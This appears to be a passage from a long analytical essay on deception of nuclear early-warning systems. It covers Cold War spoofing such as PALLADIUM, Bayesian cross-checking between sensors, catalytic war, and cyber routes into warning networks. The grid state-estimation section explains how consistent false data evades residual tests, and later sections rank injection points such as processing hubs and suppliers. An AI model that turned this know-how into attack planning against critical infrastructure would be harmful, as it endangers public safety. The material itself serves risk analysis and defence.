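For an adversary, provoking an alert that stops short of a launch is a more sensible goal than provoking a launch. Such an alert can tire and distract an opponent without starting a nuclear war.

American planners were already worried about the burden of alerts in the 1950s. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a staff report usually credited to Albert Wohlstetter, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, examined how the Soviet Union might destroy American bombers on the ground. It described air and ground crews as "painfully limited in number" and warned that a longer combat alert could reduce training and later readiness. Public air-raid alerts were so costly to the civilian economy that commanders could declare them only rarely, on quite unambiguous evidence.

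An adversary can also learn how a defence works by triggering alerts. During the 1950s and 1960s, the United States flew at least 10,000 reconnaissance missions along the Soviet and Chinese borders to locate radars and study their capabilities, according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a history published by the CIA. The crews provoked radars into responding and noted where none did. They found, for instance, that the Soviet Union had no early-warning radars along its northern borders until the early 1960s.

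In the same period the CIA did something similar with phantom aircraft. Gene Poteat, a CIA engineer, later described the PALLADIUM project, in which he and his colleagues sent Soviet air-defence radars signals resembling the echo of an approaching plane. American eavesdroppers then listened to the radar operators' reports to learn what the radars could detect, because the CIA was developing a spy plane that it hoped would be hard to see on radar. By Poteat's account, Cuban fighters chased a phantom during an operation off Cuba, and one pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight, but the engineers switched it off before he could attack.

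PALLADIUM is the clearest Cold War example of false data injection into a military radar network. It deceived operators who had good equipment and good reason to be careful. The pilot's story suggests that a false track can even affect what people think they see with their own eyes, though it is a single anecdote told decades later by a participant.

In 1981 the Reagan administration began provoking Soviet alerts with real aircraft. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on, and fighter-bombers probed the Asian and European borders. Sometimes a squadron flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute, after Soviet units had gone on alert. The flights were irregular in order to be more unsettling, with several in a week and then none for several weeks. Fischer writes that they were meant mainly to keep Soviet leaders guessing about what might come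 next, and also to look for gaps in the Soviet warning system.

Fischer takes this account from a book by Peter Schweizer, who interviewed former officials. Fischer calls Schweizer's larger thesis, that a secret American offensive brought down the Soviet Union, controversial, but he found little challenge to the descriptions of the flights. If those descriptions are right, the United States saw some advantage in provoking alerts in a nuclear rival and accepted the risk. It used real aircraft, but an adversary with access to a warning computer might hope for a similar effect without sending anything.

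The flights, which began in mid-February 1981, carried considerable risk. In May, Soviet leaders ordered their civilian and military intelligence services to start RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Fischer thinks RYAN may have been a response to the flights, and that Moscow meant its spies to make up for the gaps the Americans had found in its radars. In February 1983 the KGB told its stations abroad that the work had become especially urgent.

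The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. The KGB had concluded early in 1981, before most of the flights, that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer who revealed RYAN to the West, attributed it to Reagan's rhetoric and Soviet paranoia. American intelligence analysts judged in 1984 that the Soviet talk of war was more propaganda than real fear, though they suspected that Western exercises and reconnaissance flights had contributed to it. Fischer, however, believes the fear was genuine. If he is right, the flights helped to raise *p* in Moscow, a result the United States had strong reason to avoid.

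An alert can also be hard to end. Schelling pointed out that if both sides go on extraordinary alert, each deters the other while it stays there, but each is also in a good position to attack if the other stands down first. They would need to stand down together, at a time when misunderstandings and false alarms are more likely and people take them more seriously. A state that provoked an alert to gather information could end up in this position without planning to.

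### Hiding a real attack

A state planning a first strike has the strongest motive for deception, because it needs the warning system to fail only briefly. RAND explained in 1956 that a bomber force, unlike a city, may be gone when the bombs arrive if it receives warning. An intelligent enemy would therefore accept a smaller, less destructive first raid if that reduced the warning, and would send a second raid to stop the survivors from regrouping.

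RAND worried most that the Soviets would make preparations for war look like training. According to an intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union could send 250 aircraft in 1955 without giving any sign beforehand, and far fewer could have devastated the American bases. By 1958, as Soviet bombers regularly exercised at forward bases, intelligence officers expected the figure to be several times higher. RAND added that the Soviets might adopt some kinds of training specifically to mask an attack. This deception would involve no false data, since the sensors would be detecting real aircraft.

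For a missile attack, RAND thought the most effective option might be to use ships and aircraft outside American and Canadian territory to jam the warning radars. Years before the first warning satellites, it also cautioned that infrared detectors carried by aircraft, then only a proposal, might be susceptible to "Soviet spoofing".

False data could help an attacker hide missiles from a warning crew, either by removing them from the displays or by confusing the crew, as Hart and Goldwater feared. It could also give the crew an innocent explanation for something they had seen. *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018), a War on the Rocks article by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, describes how this might happen. An enemy might begin with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which can disable satellites and computer networks, and then try to convince American officers that the explosion was a meteorite.

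They compare this with Pearl Harbor. On the morning of the attack, two privates at a radar station saw the largest group of aircraft they had ever seen on the screen. They checked the equipment, found no fault and reported the sighting. Headquarters told them the planes were friendly bombers. That explanation came to mind because it fitted what everyone expected, not because the Japanese had planted it. An adversary would look for an explanation that fitted equally well.

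The main argument against this aim is that the attacker would gain too little, because American submarines at sea could retaliate even after a perfect surprise attack. Schelling treated warning and survivable forces as partial substitutes, which implies that a country loses most from a failed warning when its forces depend on warning to survive. Land-based missiles and bombers depend on it, as do many of the people and command posts that would have to organise a reply.

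Garwin and Harold Brown thought launch under attack could strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive. It would do so only if the attacker expected the defender to receive warning in time to launch. An enemy confident that it could delay the warning by ten minutes would have less reason to fear such a launch, especially if it attacked from submarines close to the coast. It would still face retaliation from the defender's submarines, so deception might make a first strike look less hopeless but not safe.

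The attacker would also be taking a large risk, because the deception would have to work the first time. The attacker could not fully rehearse it against the real system, because engineers might notice. A crew that recognised the false data as deliberate would have an unusually clear warning that something was about to happen. Clumsy false data could also destroy the surprise they were meant to protect. On 3 June 1980, meaningless figures were enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

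States have practised this kind of concealment against other kinds of warning. In August and September 1981, a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships, led by the aircraft carrier *Eisenhower*, crossed the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain without the Soviet Union detecting it. The ships kept radio silence, jammed radars and sent out false radar signals. They also evaded a radar satellite that the Soviets had launched to find them. Soviet reconnaissance planes later identified the fleet but could not track it, and American fighters flying from about 1,000 miles away carried out a mock attack on the planes as they refuelled. Four of the ships then spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, one of the most important Soviet military areas.

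Part of the purpose was to test whether the Soviets were reading American naval messages, as some admirals suspected. They were, through a spy ring led by a former sailor, John Walker, yet the fleet still succeeded. Its success shows that a well-prepared navy could combine silence, jamming and false signals against several kinds of sensor at once, in peacetime, while the defenders were actively looking.

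It deceived only the sensors that watched for ships and aircraft. Fischer describes gaps in Soviet ocean surveillance, tactical warning and air defence, but no false data in the system that watched for missiles. PALLADIUM also targeted air-defence radars. There is no well-known public case of an adversary injecting false data into a missile-warning system. But a state that had managed it would have good reason to keep the method secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

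### Wearing down trust

An adversary could cause false alarms long before it meant to attack, or without planning to attack. RAND saw this danger in the radar line that the United States was extending over the Atlantic and Pacific. Soviet training and weather flights could cross the line repeatedly, and even a few aircraft could raise the number of false alarms to an "intolerably high" level. The United States could do little about these flights, because interfering with them over the open ocean would violate international law and shooting intruders down would invite reprisals against American planes. RAND called any suggestion of declaring war over such traffic "simply unrealistic."

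In their War on the Rocks article, Nuño and Standley fear that an enemy could use false alarms to make the officers who judge warning data more sceptical of their equipment. They expect officers who have been misled by earlier false alarms to be reluctant to declare an emergency, particularly if they do not know that an enemy contrived those alarms and blame the equipment instead.

This is a prediction by two people with relevant experience, but they cite no case of it. June 1980 offers some evidence against it, at least over a few days, because SAC sent its crews to start their engines on 6 June just as it had on 3 June. But that was an easy precaution to take. Trust might wear away sooner among the senior officers who must decide whether to tell a president that missiles are coming, and their trust matters more.

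Engineers can lose trust too, and their response may last longer because they build it into the system. Nuño and Standley describe a problem that insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome" in the satellite network that detects nuclear explosions. If the ground software waits for several sensors to agree before it issues a report, it produces fewer false alarms but misses more real explosions. They blame the way the government buys the equipment, but an adversary who kept causing false alarms could also push engineers to require agreement between sensors. The adversary would then benefit in every later crisis, even if it had lost access to the system.

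RAND argued that SAC had to respond to some false alarms, because a force that always waited for certainty might respond too late to a real attack. It proposed graded responses. Crews might assemble on weak evidence, aircraft might take off on stronger evidence, and bombers sent towards the Soviet Union would turn back automatically unless they received a further order. The more drastic the response, the fewer false alarms should be able to trigger it. RAND even thought false alarms would be useful, because they would come at random and give everyone realistic practice.

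That last argument depends on false alarms being random. Faults and seagulls cause alarms at unpredictable times, so crews who practise on them learn to handle a fair sample of surprises. An adversary could repeat the same pattern at the same hour, with the same harmless ending, until crews learned to expect that ending. It could then use the pattern to cover a real attack. Graded responses would still help, since a crew could take the first small steps without having to believe the alarm.

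Each false alarm an adversary causes gives investigators another chance to find the source. If an intruder had produced the false missile counts of June 1980, NORAD's repairs might have ended its access. An intruder saving that access for a war would hesitate to risk it just to tire officers. Tiring them makes more sense for an adversary who can cause alarms from outside the system, as RAND's Soviet pilots could, because the United States would learn little from each alarm that would help it stop the next.

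### Starting a war between two others

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately sets off. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, popularized the term in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which lists it among the ways a nuclear war could begin. The main objection to provoking a launch is that the missiles would be aimed at whoever provoked it, but this would not apply to a third party.

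Possible culprits include a weaker nuclear state that wants two stronger ones to destroy each other, a country losing a war that hopes to draw in a powerful ally, and a terrorist group. Schelling mentioned predictions that "petty dictators" would soon be able to frighten the great powers with a nuclear explosion. He also retold the plot of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which a small country bombs Naples, an unknown attacker bombs Tel Aviv, and bombs then fall on Washington. The Americans retaliate against Russia, a decision that someone had to make within minutes and that the survivors in Australia think was wrong.

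Shute's small countries needed bombs to provoke a war. False data might provoke one without a bomb, which would increase the number of possible culprits. A third party would also have to deceive only one of its two targets, and could choose the more vulnerable one. If that country went on alert, the chain reaction that a defence official could not rule out in 1980 might follow without any more false data.

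There are good reasons to doubt that a third party could start a nuclear war this way. A country that waits until the predicted time of impact, which may be half an hour away or less, will know that the attack was not real when no missiles land. The third party would therefore have to provoke a launch within the flight time, and it could not do so with false data alone against a country that had already decided to wait for explosions. Schelling argued more generally that mischief leads to full-scale war only where there is a great advantage in speed. Where neither side gains much by striking an hour sooner, leaders can take the time to find out who was responsible.

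The two governments could also talk. Schelling suggested that after an accident or mischief by a third party, each might reassure the other that it was not responding as if it had been attacked. Even a message asking the other side to "sit still until the dust settles" could help. But a real attacker would send the same message. The message would be more credible with evidence the recipient could check, and Schelling proposed keeping observers ready whom each country could invite to verify that its forces were standing down.

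The culprit would also be in danger. Fallout and economic collapse could harm it even if it stayed neutral, and if the deception failed, two angry nuclear powers would be looking for it. A desperate state might weigh these risks differently from a government with something to lose. Catalytic war gives an adversary the clearest reason to provoke a launch, but it is also the most demanding aim, and the adversary may have fewer resources than the countries it wants to deceive.

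### Innocent faults that looked like attacks

Before the alerts of 1979 and 1980, Americans had at least twice suspected enemy action when the cause was innocent. On 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the missile-warning radars at the same moment. The lines were supposed to be independent, so a Soviet attack on the warning sites seemed a plausible explanation. SAC ordered its alert crews to prepare for takeoff. An American bomber flying near the radar at Thule, in Greenland, then reported that the base was still there. All the lines turned out to run through a single relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

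SAC had reason to react as it did, since a real attack might have begun with the same silence. In 1956 RAND had proposed using lost connections as a warning. When a long-distance telephone circuit broke, an alarm rang at the main exchanges connected to it, and RAND saw this as the beginning of a national system for detecting bombs. But it said the system would also need detectors for light, radiation or pressure, to rule out wind, fire and earthquakes as causes. In 1961 the bomber crew's report provided a similar independent check.

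In late 1975, intense infrared light from the Soviet Union flooded the sensors of American warning satellites. Some Americans suspected that the Soviets were using lasers to blind the satellites, which would have been a serious step towards war. The Pentagon concluded that the light came from fires along natural-gas pipelines. The satellites had detected a large source of heat, as they were designed to, but people had misidentified its cause.

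In both cases officers had time to learn more, because nothing else pointed to war. The same faults would have been harder to dismiss during a crisis, or soon after the discovery of a real attempt to deceive the system. In a present-day scenario from War on the Rocks, India and Pakistan are close to war when a solar storm cuts off the electricity in one of them. Its leaders might take the blackout for the effect of a nuclear explosion high above the country. Nuño and Standley want the United States to publish the data from its detonation sensors directly, so that such leaders could check for themselves whether a bomb had gone off.

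## How much protection does cross-checking between sensors give?

In November 1961, a bomber crew's report reassured Strategic Air Command (SAC) when its telephone lines were dead. American missile warning now has a routine second source because it compares data from infrared satellites and radars, a practice called dual phenomenology. This protects well against an error in one kind of sensor but much less well against anything that affects both at once, as a careful adversary would try to do.

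### What a second sensor adds

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A small example with invented numbers shows what a second sensor adds. In the example, the chance of a missile attack in a given period is one in a million. If an attack comes, a satellite detects it with probability 0.99 and a radar with probability 0.95. If no attack comes, each gives a false alarm with probability 0.001. Their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in the other.

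The satellite reports an attack before the radar could have seen anything. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001.

When the satellite raises an alarm, an attack is still very unlikely, at about 0.1 per cent. The satellite rarely gives a false alarm, but real attacks are so much rarer that false alarms outnumber true ones by about a thousand to one.

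If the radar then reports an attack too, the probability that the attack is real rises to about 48 per cent, almost 500 times what it was after the first report. A trillion such periods would contain a million attacks, and both sensors would report 940,500 of them (0.99 × 0.95 of a million). Both would also give a false alarm in the same period about a million times (0.001 × 0.001 of a trillion), so 940,500 of about 1.94 million double alarms would be real. If the radar had detected nothing when it should have been able to detect an attack, the probability would have dropped to about one in 20,000.

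The result depends heavily on how likely officers thought an attack was before any alarm. In a crisis, they might put the chance at one in a thousand. A single satellite report would then raise it to about 50 per cent, the same level that two reports would produce in quiet times.

### When both reports could be forged

If there is also a one in 100,000 chance that an adversary puts matching false data into both sensors' reports in a given period, a trillion periods would contain ten million more double alarms, all of them false. Real attacks would then account for 940,500 of nearly 12 million double alarms, so the probability of an attack after a double alarm would fall from 48 to about 8 per cent.

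A true warning loses most of its value if the crew knows that someone could have forged it, even when the sensors are as good as before and the adversary has never touched them. An attacker might therefore benefit from letting its rival suspect that it can inject false data, even if it cannot.

The drop is so large because the example makes forgery ten times as likely as attack. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to one in a thousand and left the chance of forgery unchanged, the probability that a double alarm meant a real attack would be nearly 99 per cent. But an adversary also has more reason to forge data in a crisis. If the chance of forgery also rose a thousandfold, to one in a hundred, the figure would fall back to about 9 per cent. Engineers cannot estimate the chance of forgery by watching the system in quiet years, as they could with a chip's failure rate.

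A crew that discovers the forgery can dismiss the alarm only if tampering is no more likely before an attack than at other times. Hart and Goldwater feared the opposite, that false data might come just before real missiles. Suppose that an attacker would tamper with the data before one attack in ten. In a trillion periods, tampering would accompany 100,000 attacks and also happen ten million times with no attack. Discovering tampering would thus raise the probability of an attack from one in a million to about one in a hundred. A crew that had reached 8 per cent after a double alarm should drop to about 1 per cent on learning that both reports were forged. That is still 10,000 times the level it started from, and the crew would no longer trust the sensors it needed to check whether an attack was under way.

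Procedures for judging a threat seem to have taken account of this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. According to its *Appendix and Supplement*, the standard of evidence drops in a crisis. One type of sensor is then enough for a high-confidence assessment, and "the loss of a tactical sensor to presumed hostile action" counts as a positive report. The arithmetic supports both changes, but they also make deception easier, because an adversary in a crisis would need to deceive only one kind of sensor, or perhaps just disable one.

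An accident could have the same effect. In his later RAND paper, Barrett imagines a decayed Russian system with only one satellite in position to see the northern United States. The satellite detects flares near the American missile fields, which might be launches, burning gas or sunlight on clouds. Orbital debris then destroys it, and Russian officers have to decide whether it was sabotaged. If they treated its loss as hostile, they would count two signs of an attack when there had been none.

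### The price of requiring agreement

A crew that waits for both sensors before reporting an attack will make fewer false reports and miss more real attacks. With the same invented figures, and leaving forgery out of the probabilities, the choice looks like this:

| Rule | Chance of reporting a real attack | Chance of a false alarm | Sensors an adversary must deceive to fake an attack | Sensors it must deceive to hide one |
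|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must report | 0.94 | 1 in a million | 2 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0.9995 | about 1 in 500 | 1 | 2 |

The strict rule misses about one attack in 17, and the loose one misses one in 2,000. The last two columns matter more against an adversary. Requiring sensors to agree makes a false attack harder to stage, but it lets an adversary hide a real one by corrupting whichever sensor is easier to reach. A nuclear rival has more reason to hide an attack than to provoke one, so the strict rule may be the wrong choice against the most likely deception, even though it protects best against accidents.

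The "silent sensor syndrome" that Nuño and Standley described in War on the Rocks is an example of this trade-off in the network that detects nuclear explosions. If four sensors each detect 95 per cent of explosions, a system that lets any one of them report alone misses almost nothing, but one that requires all four to agree reports only 81 per cent. The government then has to buy more sensors to make up the loss, which helps if the rule requires only some of them to agree. With three such sensors and a rule that any two are enough, detection recovers to about 99 per cent.

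The explosion detectors can also confirm a missile warning. A flash at the end of an infrared track, with the right mix of light, radiation and electromagnetic pulse, would prove that the missile was nuclear. This is better evidence than a radar echo, but it arrives only after the first warhead has exploded, too late for anyone who wants to launch before the warheads land.

Waiting for radar also takes time. In Marsh's model, from her Naval Postgraduate School thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), the system has assessed the satellite's report about two and a half minutes after launch, and radar confirms it three to seven minutes later. NORAD's assessment takes another half minute, and carrying out a launch order takes three minutes. Against missiles from Soviet territory, with a flight time of 30 minutes, the president would have 17 to 21 minutes to decide. Against submarine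 missiles that landed after 12 minutes, he would have three minutes at best and none at worst.

NORAD's commander would report "low confidence" until a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. Marsh doubted that any president would order a launch on a low-confidence report. An adversary attacking from submarines might therefore only need to delay the second sensor's report by a few minutes, which is easier than blocking it entirely.

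### False data that pass the test

Engineers have studied false data injection most precisely in electricity grids, which have many sensors and physics simple enough to write as equations. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker could defeat the standard check for bad readings.

A control centre cannot measure everything in a grid directly, so it estimates the grid's condition from many meters. The simplified model is

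*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknowns the operators want to estimate, and *e* is the small random error in each reading. The matrix *H* describes how the readings depend on the unknowns, given the layout of the grid. A computer finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, which is the overall size of the difference between *z* and *Hx̂*, the readings that the estimate implies. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the operators assume some readings are bad.

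The simplest case has three sensors that all measure the same quantity. *H* is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of their readings. In this example, the true value is 10, and an attacker changes some of the readings to 16.

| Readings | Estimate | Differences from the estimate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 16, 10, 10 | 12 | 4, −2, −2 | 4.9 |
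| 16, 16, 10 | 14 | 2, 2, −4 | 4.9 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The residual is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the three readings and their mean. If the sensors' errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the operators accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of tests, the threshold is about 2.4. The test detects an attacker who changes one or two readings, but it can't detect an error that is the same in all three.

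The third row is also a problem, because the test detects an error but the worst-fitting reading is the only genuine one. Early methods removed the worst-fitting reading and ran the test again, which here would leave two forged readings in perfect agreement. Power engineers knew that related errors could mislead these methods in this way and designed better ones for identifying bad readings. However, Liu and colleagues pointed out that all of these methods used the residual to decide whether any bad readings were present.

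The general result takes one line. If an attacker adds a list of errors *a* to the readings, and this shifts the estimate by *c*, the new difference is

(*z* + *a*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = (*z* − *Hx̂*) + (*a* − *Hc*).

If *a* = *Hc*, the last bracket is zero and the residual does not change. The injected errors *a* then match the changes in the readings that a real change of *c* in the grid would have produced. In the example, *c* is 6 and *a* is 6 for each sensor. The test measures how well the readings agree with one another, so it cannot detect false readings that are all consistent.

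An attacker can always build such a picture by controlling *m* − *n* + 1 meters, where *m* is the number of meters and *n* the number of unknowns. With three sensors and one unknown, that means all three. In a large grid, an attacker may need far fewer meters than the formula gives, because each meter measures only its own neighbourhood. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to compromise ten meters to alter one chosen quantity, but only four at the grid's weakest point.

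Liu and colleagues acknowledged that the attacker must know the layout of the grid, which companies usually keep secret, and must alter the readings before the computer uses them. They ran their attacks in simulation on a simplified model. The two requirements make an attack harder to carry out, but the test is still of little value against an attacker who meets them.

### What carries over to missile warning

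No single equation connects a satellite's report of a plume to the radar echoes that follow minutes later. Someone forging both would have to make the two consistent with the same missiles, at the right times and places, through equipment at different sites with different crews. That is harder than changing three readings from 10 to 16, mainly because the two sensors rely on different physics.

People can also use evidence that no formula includes, such as advance notice of a Soviet test or a telephone call to the sensor site. Marsh wrote that by 1985, NORAD would probably look for a fault before calling a Threat Assessment Conference if a site did not confirm what NORAD's displays showed. By her figures, conferences about possible threats rose from 149 in 1980 to 255 in 1983, yet officers called no Threat Assessment Conference from 1981 to 1983. Telephoning a site lets officers compare a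 display with the sensor behind it. This kind of comparison exposed the false data in 1979 and 1980, while agreement between satellites and radars played little part.

The grid research does apply where the two kinds of data share a link or a computer. Barrett likewise notes in a RAND paper that dual phenomenology does not screen out false alarms that arise outside the sensors, like those of June 1980. An intruder who altered the data after NORAD combined them would need access to only one place, however many sensors supplied them. In the formula, *m* is therefore the number of separate paths to the person who decides. By that count, SAC in 1980 had two paths for data on a submarine attack but only one for data from the northern radars.

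Barrett adds a second limit, that some real events can look like an attack to both kinds of sensor even when no data is false. If the United States put conventional warheads on long-range missiles and fired one on a path near Russia, Russian satellites and radars would both correctly report a ballistic missile. The spread of missiles to more countries creates similar risks. Adding sensors does not help, because the uncertainty is about the missile's purpose.

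Two warning signs can also share a cause even when separate equipment detects them. Barrett's clearest example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a Soviet system that would let an officer in a bunker launch missiles after the leadership had died. By most accounts, it checks for both signs of a nuclear explosion, such as light, radioactivity and shock waves, and a loss of contact with headquarters. A terrorist bomb in Moscow could trigger the sensors and cut the lines at the same instant. Barrett concludes that a reliable version would have to be "essentially immune" to tampering and spoofing. Western analysts disagree about how fully the Soviet Union ever deployed Perimeter.

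China may have less of this protection than either of the older nuclear powers. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that its version of launch on warning probably lacks dual phenomenology. They think China will probably look for technical remedies, since political safeguards could slow its response. They also report Chinese interest in merging data from different types of sensor. Merging would allow readings from one type to be checked against another, but it would also put the data in one system, where an intruder could alter all of it.

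### Estimates of the risk

Several studies have estimated how often false alarms might lead to war, and their answers depend largely on how independent the sensors' false alarms are. Marsh's estimate, the simplest, treats the six Threat Assessment Conferences that NORAD held between 1977 and 1983 as roughly one false alarm a year. If a president launched on a warning from only one kind of sensor, an accidental war might come after about a year. She called this a lower bound on the time before a war, because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade the president.

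If a leader waited for dual phenomenology, meaning confirmation from two different types of sensor, a mistaken launch would require two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch. For missiles with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumed that false alarms come at random at an average rate *λ*, so the chance of another one within a short time *k* is about *λk*. With one alarm a year, this chance is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. She concluded that such an overlap would happen about once in 19,467 years, or once in 58,400 years for submarine missiles, which have a nine-minute window.

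The gap between one year and 19,467 years comes entirely from the assumption that the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a thousand had a cause that produced both kinds of report, the expected wait would fall to about 950 years. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic figure. Two of Marsh's six alarms, those of November 1979 and June 1980, began in NORAD's equipment and not in a sensor, and the conference of March 1980 concerned real Soviet missiles. Her data are little help in estimating how often satellites and radars err separately, which her calculation needed. She left sabotage out of the model and acknowledged that it would shorten the wait, but she did not estimate by how much.

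A year later, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's figures in *Accidental Nuclear War* and reached a far more alarming result. They estimated that, under launch on warning, there was about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that a launch would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. In her view, this ignored the people who have to decide.

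Her objection to the automatic launch is sound, but the time officers take to resolve an alarm does matter, and Barrett and colleagues kept that part of the idea in their model. The model uses a fault tree, a diagram that works down from a feared event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In quiet times, a false alarm leads to war only if it is serious, officers promote it to the highest level and a leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a minor alarm also counts as serious if officers cannot explain it before the leader must choose. An adversary could exploit this crisis rule without forging two matching reports, just by keeping the officers puzzled, as the failing chip did for 33 minutes on 3 June 1980.

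Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees promise in such methods, which engineers already use for nuclear power and spaceflight, but warns that they are difficult to apply to nuclear deterrence. Deliberate interference makes this harder. Li, Abdel-Khalik and colleagues (2018), in *Development of Defenses against False Data Injection Attacks for Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that reliability methods cannot distinguish an accident staged by an attacker from an ordinary equipment failure, especially if the attacker has falsified everything the operators see. They were writing about reactors, where the usual consistency checks rest on physical laws such as the conservation of energy. They warn that an attacker who had learned how the plant behaves could produce false readings that obey those laws.

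## What have computer networks changed?

An attacker who wants to forge consistent readings must first reach the data. In 1980 that would have meant getting access to a sensor site, a communications line or NORAD's computers. Digital networks have since linked more sensors, users and suppliers, so an attacker might reach the data from more places. These networks have also made it easier to check one source against another.

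Worry about hackers began soon after the Senate report. By some accounts, the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager accidentally breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, prompted President Reagan to order a review of the nuclear command system's security. In a 1984 directive, he warned that foreign nations already made extensive use of the technology for exploiting such systems. The United States still went on digitising. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), it began a major modernisation in 2017, with more than $77 billion for replacing old analogue equipment.

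*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) describes how the structure of early-warning networks has changed. For most of the nuclear age, launch warning relied on a few satellites that rarely did any other job. Today many more sensors send data to a small number of large processing centres, where software combines them. Network theorists call these centres hubs, or points with many links to others. A network with many points and many routes between them, such as the internet, keeps working after losing many points at random. A network built around a few hubs is faster and easier to control, which governments want for nuclear systems, but it can fail after far fewer losses.

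Computer networks make a single sensor less important to an adversary and a hub more important. Schneider thinks it would be very hard to change the overall picture by corrupting separate sensors, because an adversary would need a different way into each one, and software can discard a reading that doesn't fit the rest. But the sensors she has in mind include reconnaissance aircraft and listening posts, while warning of a missile attack still comes mainly from infrared satellites and a handful of large radars. She makes an exception for warning that only a few sensors can supply, which seems to include much of strategic warning.

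### Altering, blocking and imitating data

In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, Unal and Lewis (2018) distinguish three ways of interfering with data. Data manipulation alters the information that missile systems and their operators receive. Cyber jamming blocks a system with a denial-of-service attack, which typically overloads it until legitimate users cannot get through. Cyber spoofing creates false information that seems to come from a legitimate source.

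An attacker must intercept a genuine message to manipulate its data, but can spoof a message by inventing it and imitating its source well enough to be believed. Unal and Lewis are most worried about spoofing, which they think could "hijack decision-making".

They list thirteen areas of the nuclear enterprise that might be open to attack, from laboratories to submarine positioning data. Only a few bear directly on warning, chiefly the centres that interpret intelligence and the links between command centres, including those of allies. They are cautious about the American warning system, writing that an attacker who compromised some of its main sites would at least reduce confidence in dual phenomenology, which would weaken even a true warning.

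### Where false data could enter

An adversary can deceive a sensor without touching a computer, by placing a real object, a heat source or a transmitter where the sensor will detect it. The CIA's PALLADIUM engineers did this when they made phantom aircraft appear on Soviet radars, and Unal and Lewis cite a 2017 press article about Russian work on a device that could imitate jets, rockets or a missile attack. All the later checks still apply, and the most useful is a second sensor that relies on different physics. Telephoning the site would help less than it did in 1980, because the crew there would truthfully confirm what their sensor had received.

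Data then travel from the sensor by radio, satellite link or cable. An attacker must be within range to interfere with a radio relay, and must also get past the encryption to insert a message rather than noise. Satellite links pose similar problems, but Schneider considers their ground stations easier targets because they stay in one place. She rates cables as the most secure because tampering with one requires physical access, which is hard to get on a country's own territory but easier under the sea. She also expects military work on delivering malicious code by radio to make access easier. If an attacker took over one link, the crew could still compare its reports with those from other sensors, or use another line to ask the site what it had sent.

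A processing centre is a more valuable target because data from many sensors come together there. An attacker could cut off its electricity or cooling, but Schneider expects backups to keep the disruption short. An attacker could also disrupt the links that carry data in and out, or insert or alter data while everything appeared to work, which she considers the most dangerous option. To do this, the attacker would need access to the centre's network or to something the centre trusts. Staff could then reliably check the centre's data only against information that bypasses it, such as the direct sensor feeds that reached Strategic Air Command in 1980.

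An attacker could corrupt equipment through its suppliers before it is installed. Unal and Lewis point out that private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons systems, and that software makers often leave a hidden entrance for later repairs, which an attacker may discover. Intruders breached the defence companies General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman several times in 2010, and Lockheed Martin suffered a significant attack in 2011. These facts do not show that anyone has corrupted a warning system through its suppliers. To do so, an attacker would have to plan years ahead without knowing exactly where a part would end up. Cross-checks between satellites and radars would still work if the two used different parts, but a corrupted component that they shared could affect both. Schneider warns that buying many sensors from one vendor could create this kind of common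 weakness.

Test and exercise data are also dangerous because the defenders write them to look like a real attack, in the right format. An intruder who could move a test scenario to the live displays would not need to invent a convincing raid, but would need access to both the test and live systems or to the barrier between them. In November 1979 a test scenario reached the live displays without any adversary. Direct data from the sensors showed that it was false, and that check would still work against an intruder who had touched only the test data. Notice of scheduled tests helped the crews in March 1980, but it would not help against a scenario released at another time.

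Finally, an intruder could falsify what a single screen displays. This would deceive only the people who rely on that screen, and they could compare it with what others see, as the command posts did in June 1980.

False warnings can also enter the channels that inform the public, as in 2023, when someone sent a fake nuclear alert through an Israeli warning app. Getting a message into an app is very different from getting one into NORAD, and such an alert does not pass through the sensors and conferences a leader would rely on, but it could still add to the confusion. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) lists worrying events on social media among the factors that could put more stress on decision-makers in a crisis and lead them to miscalculate.

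### How hard would an intrusion be?
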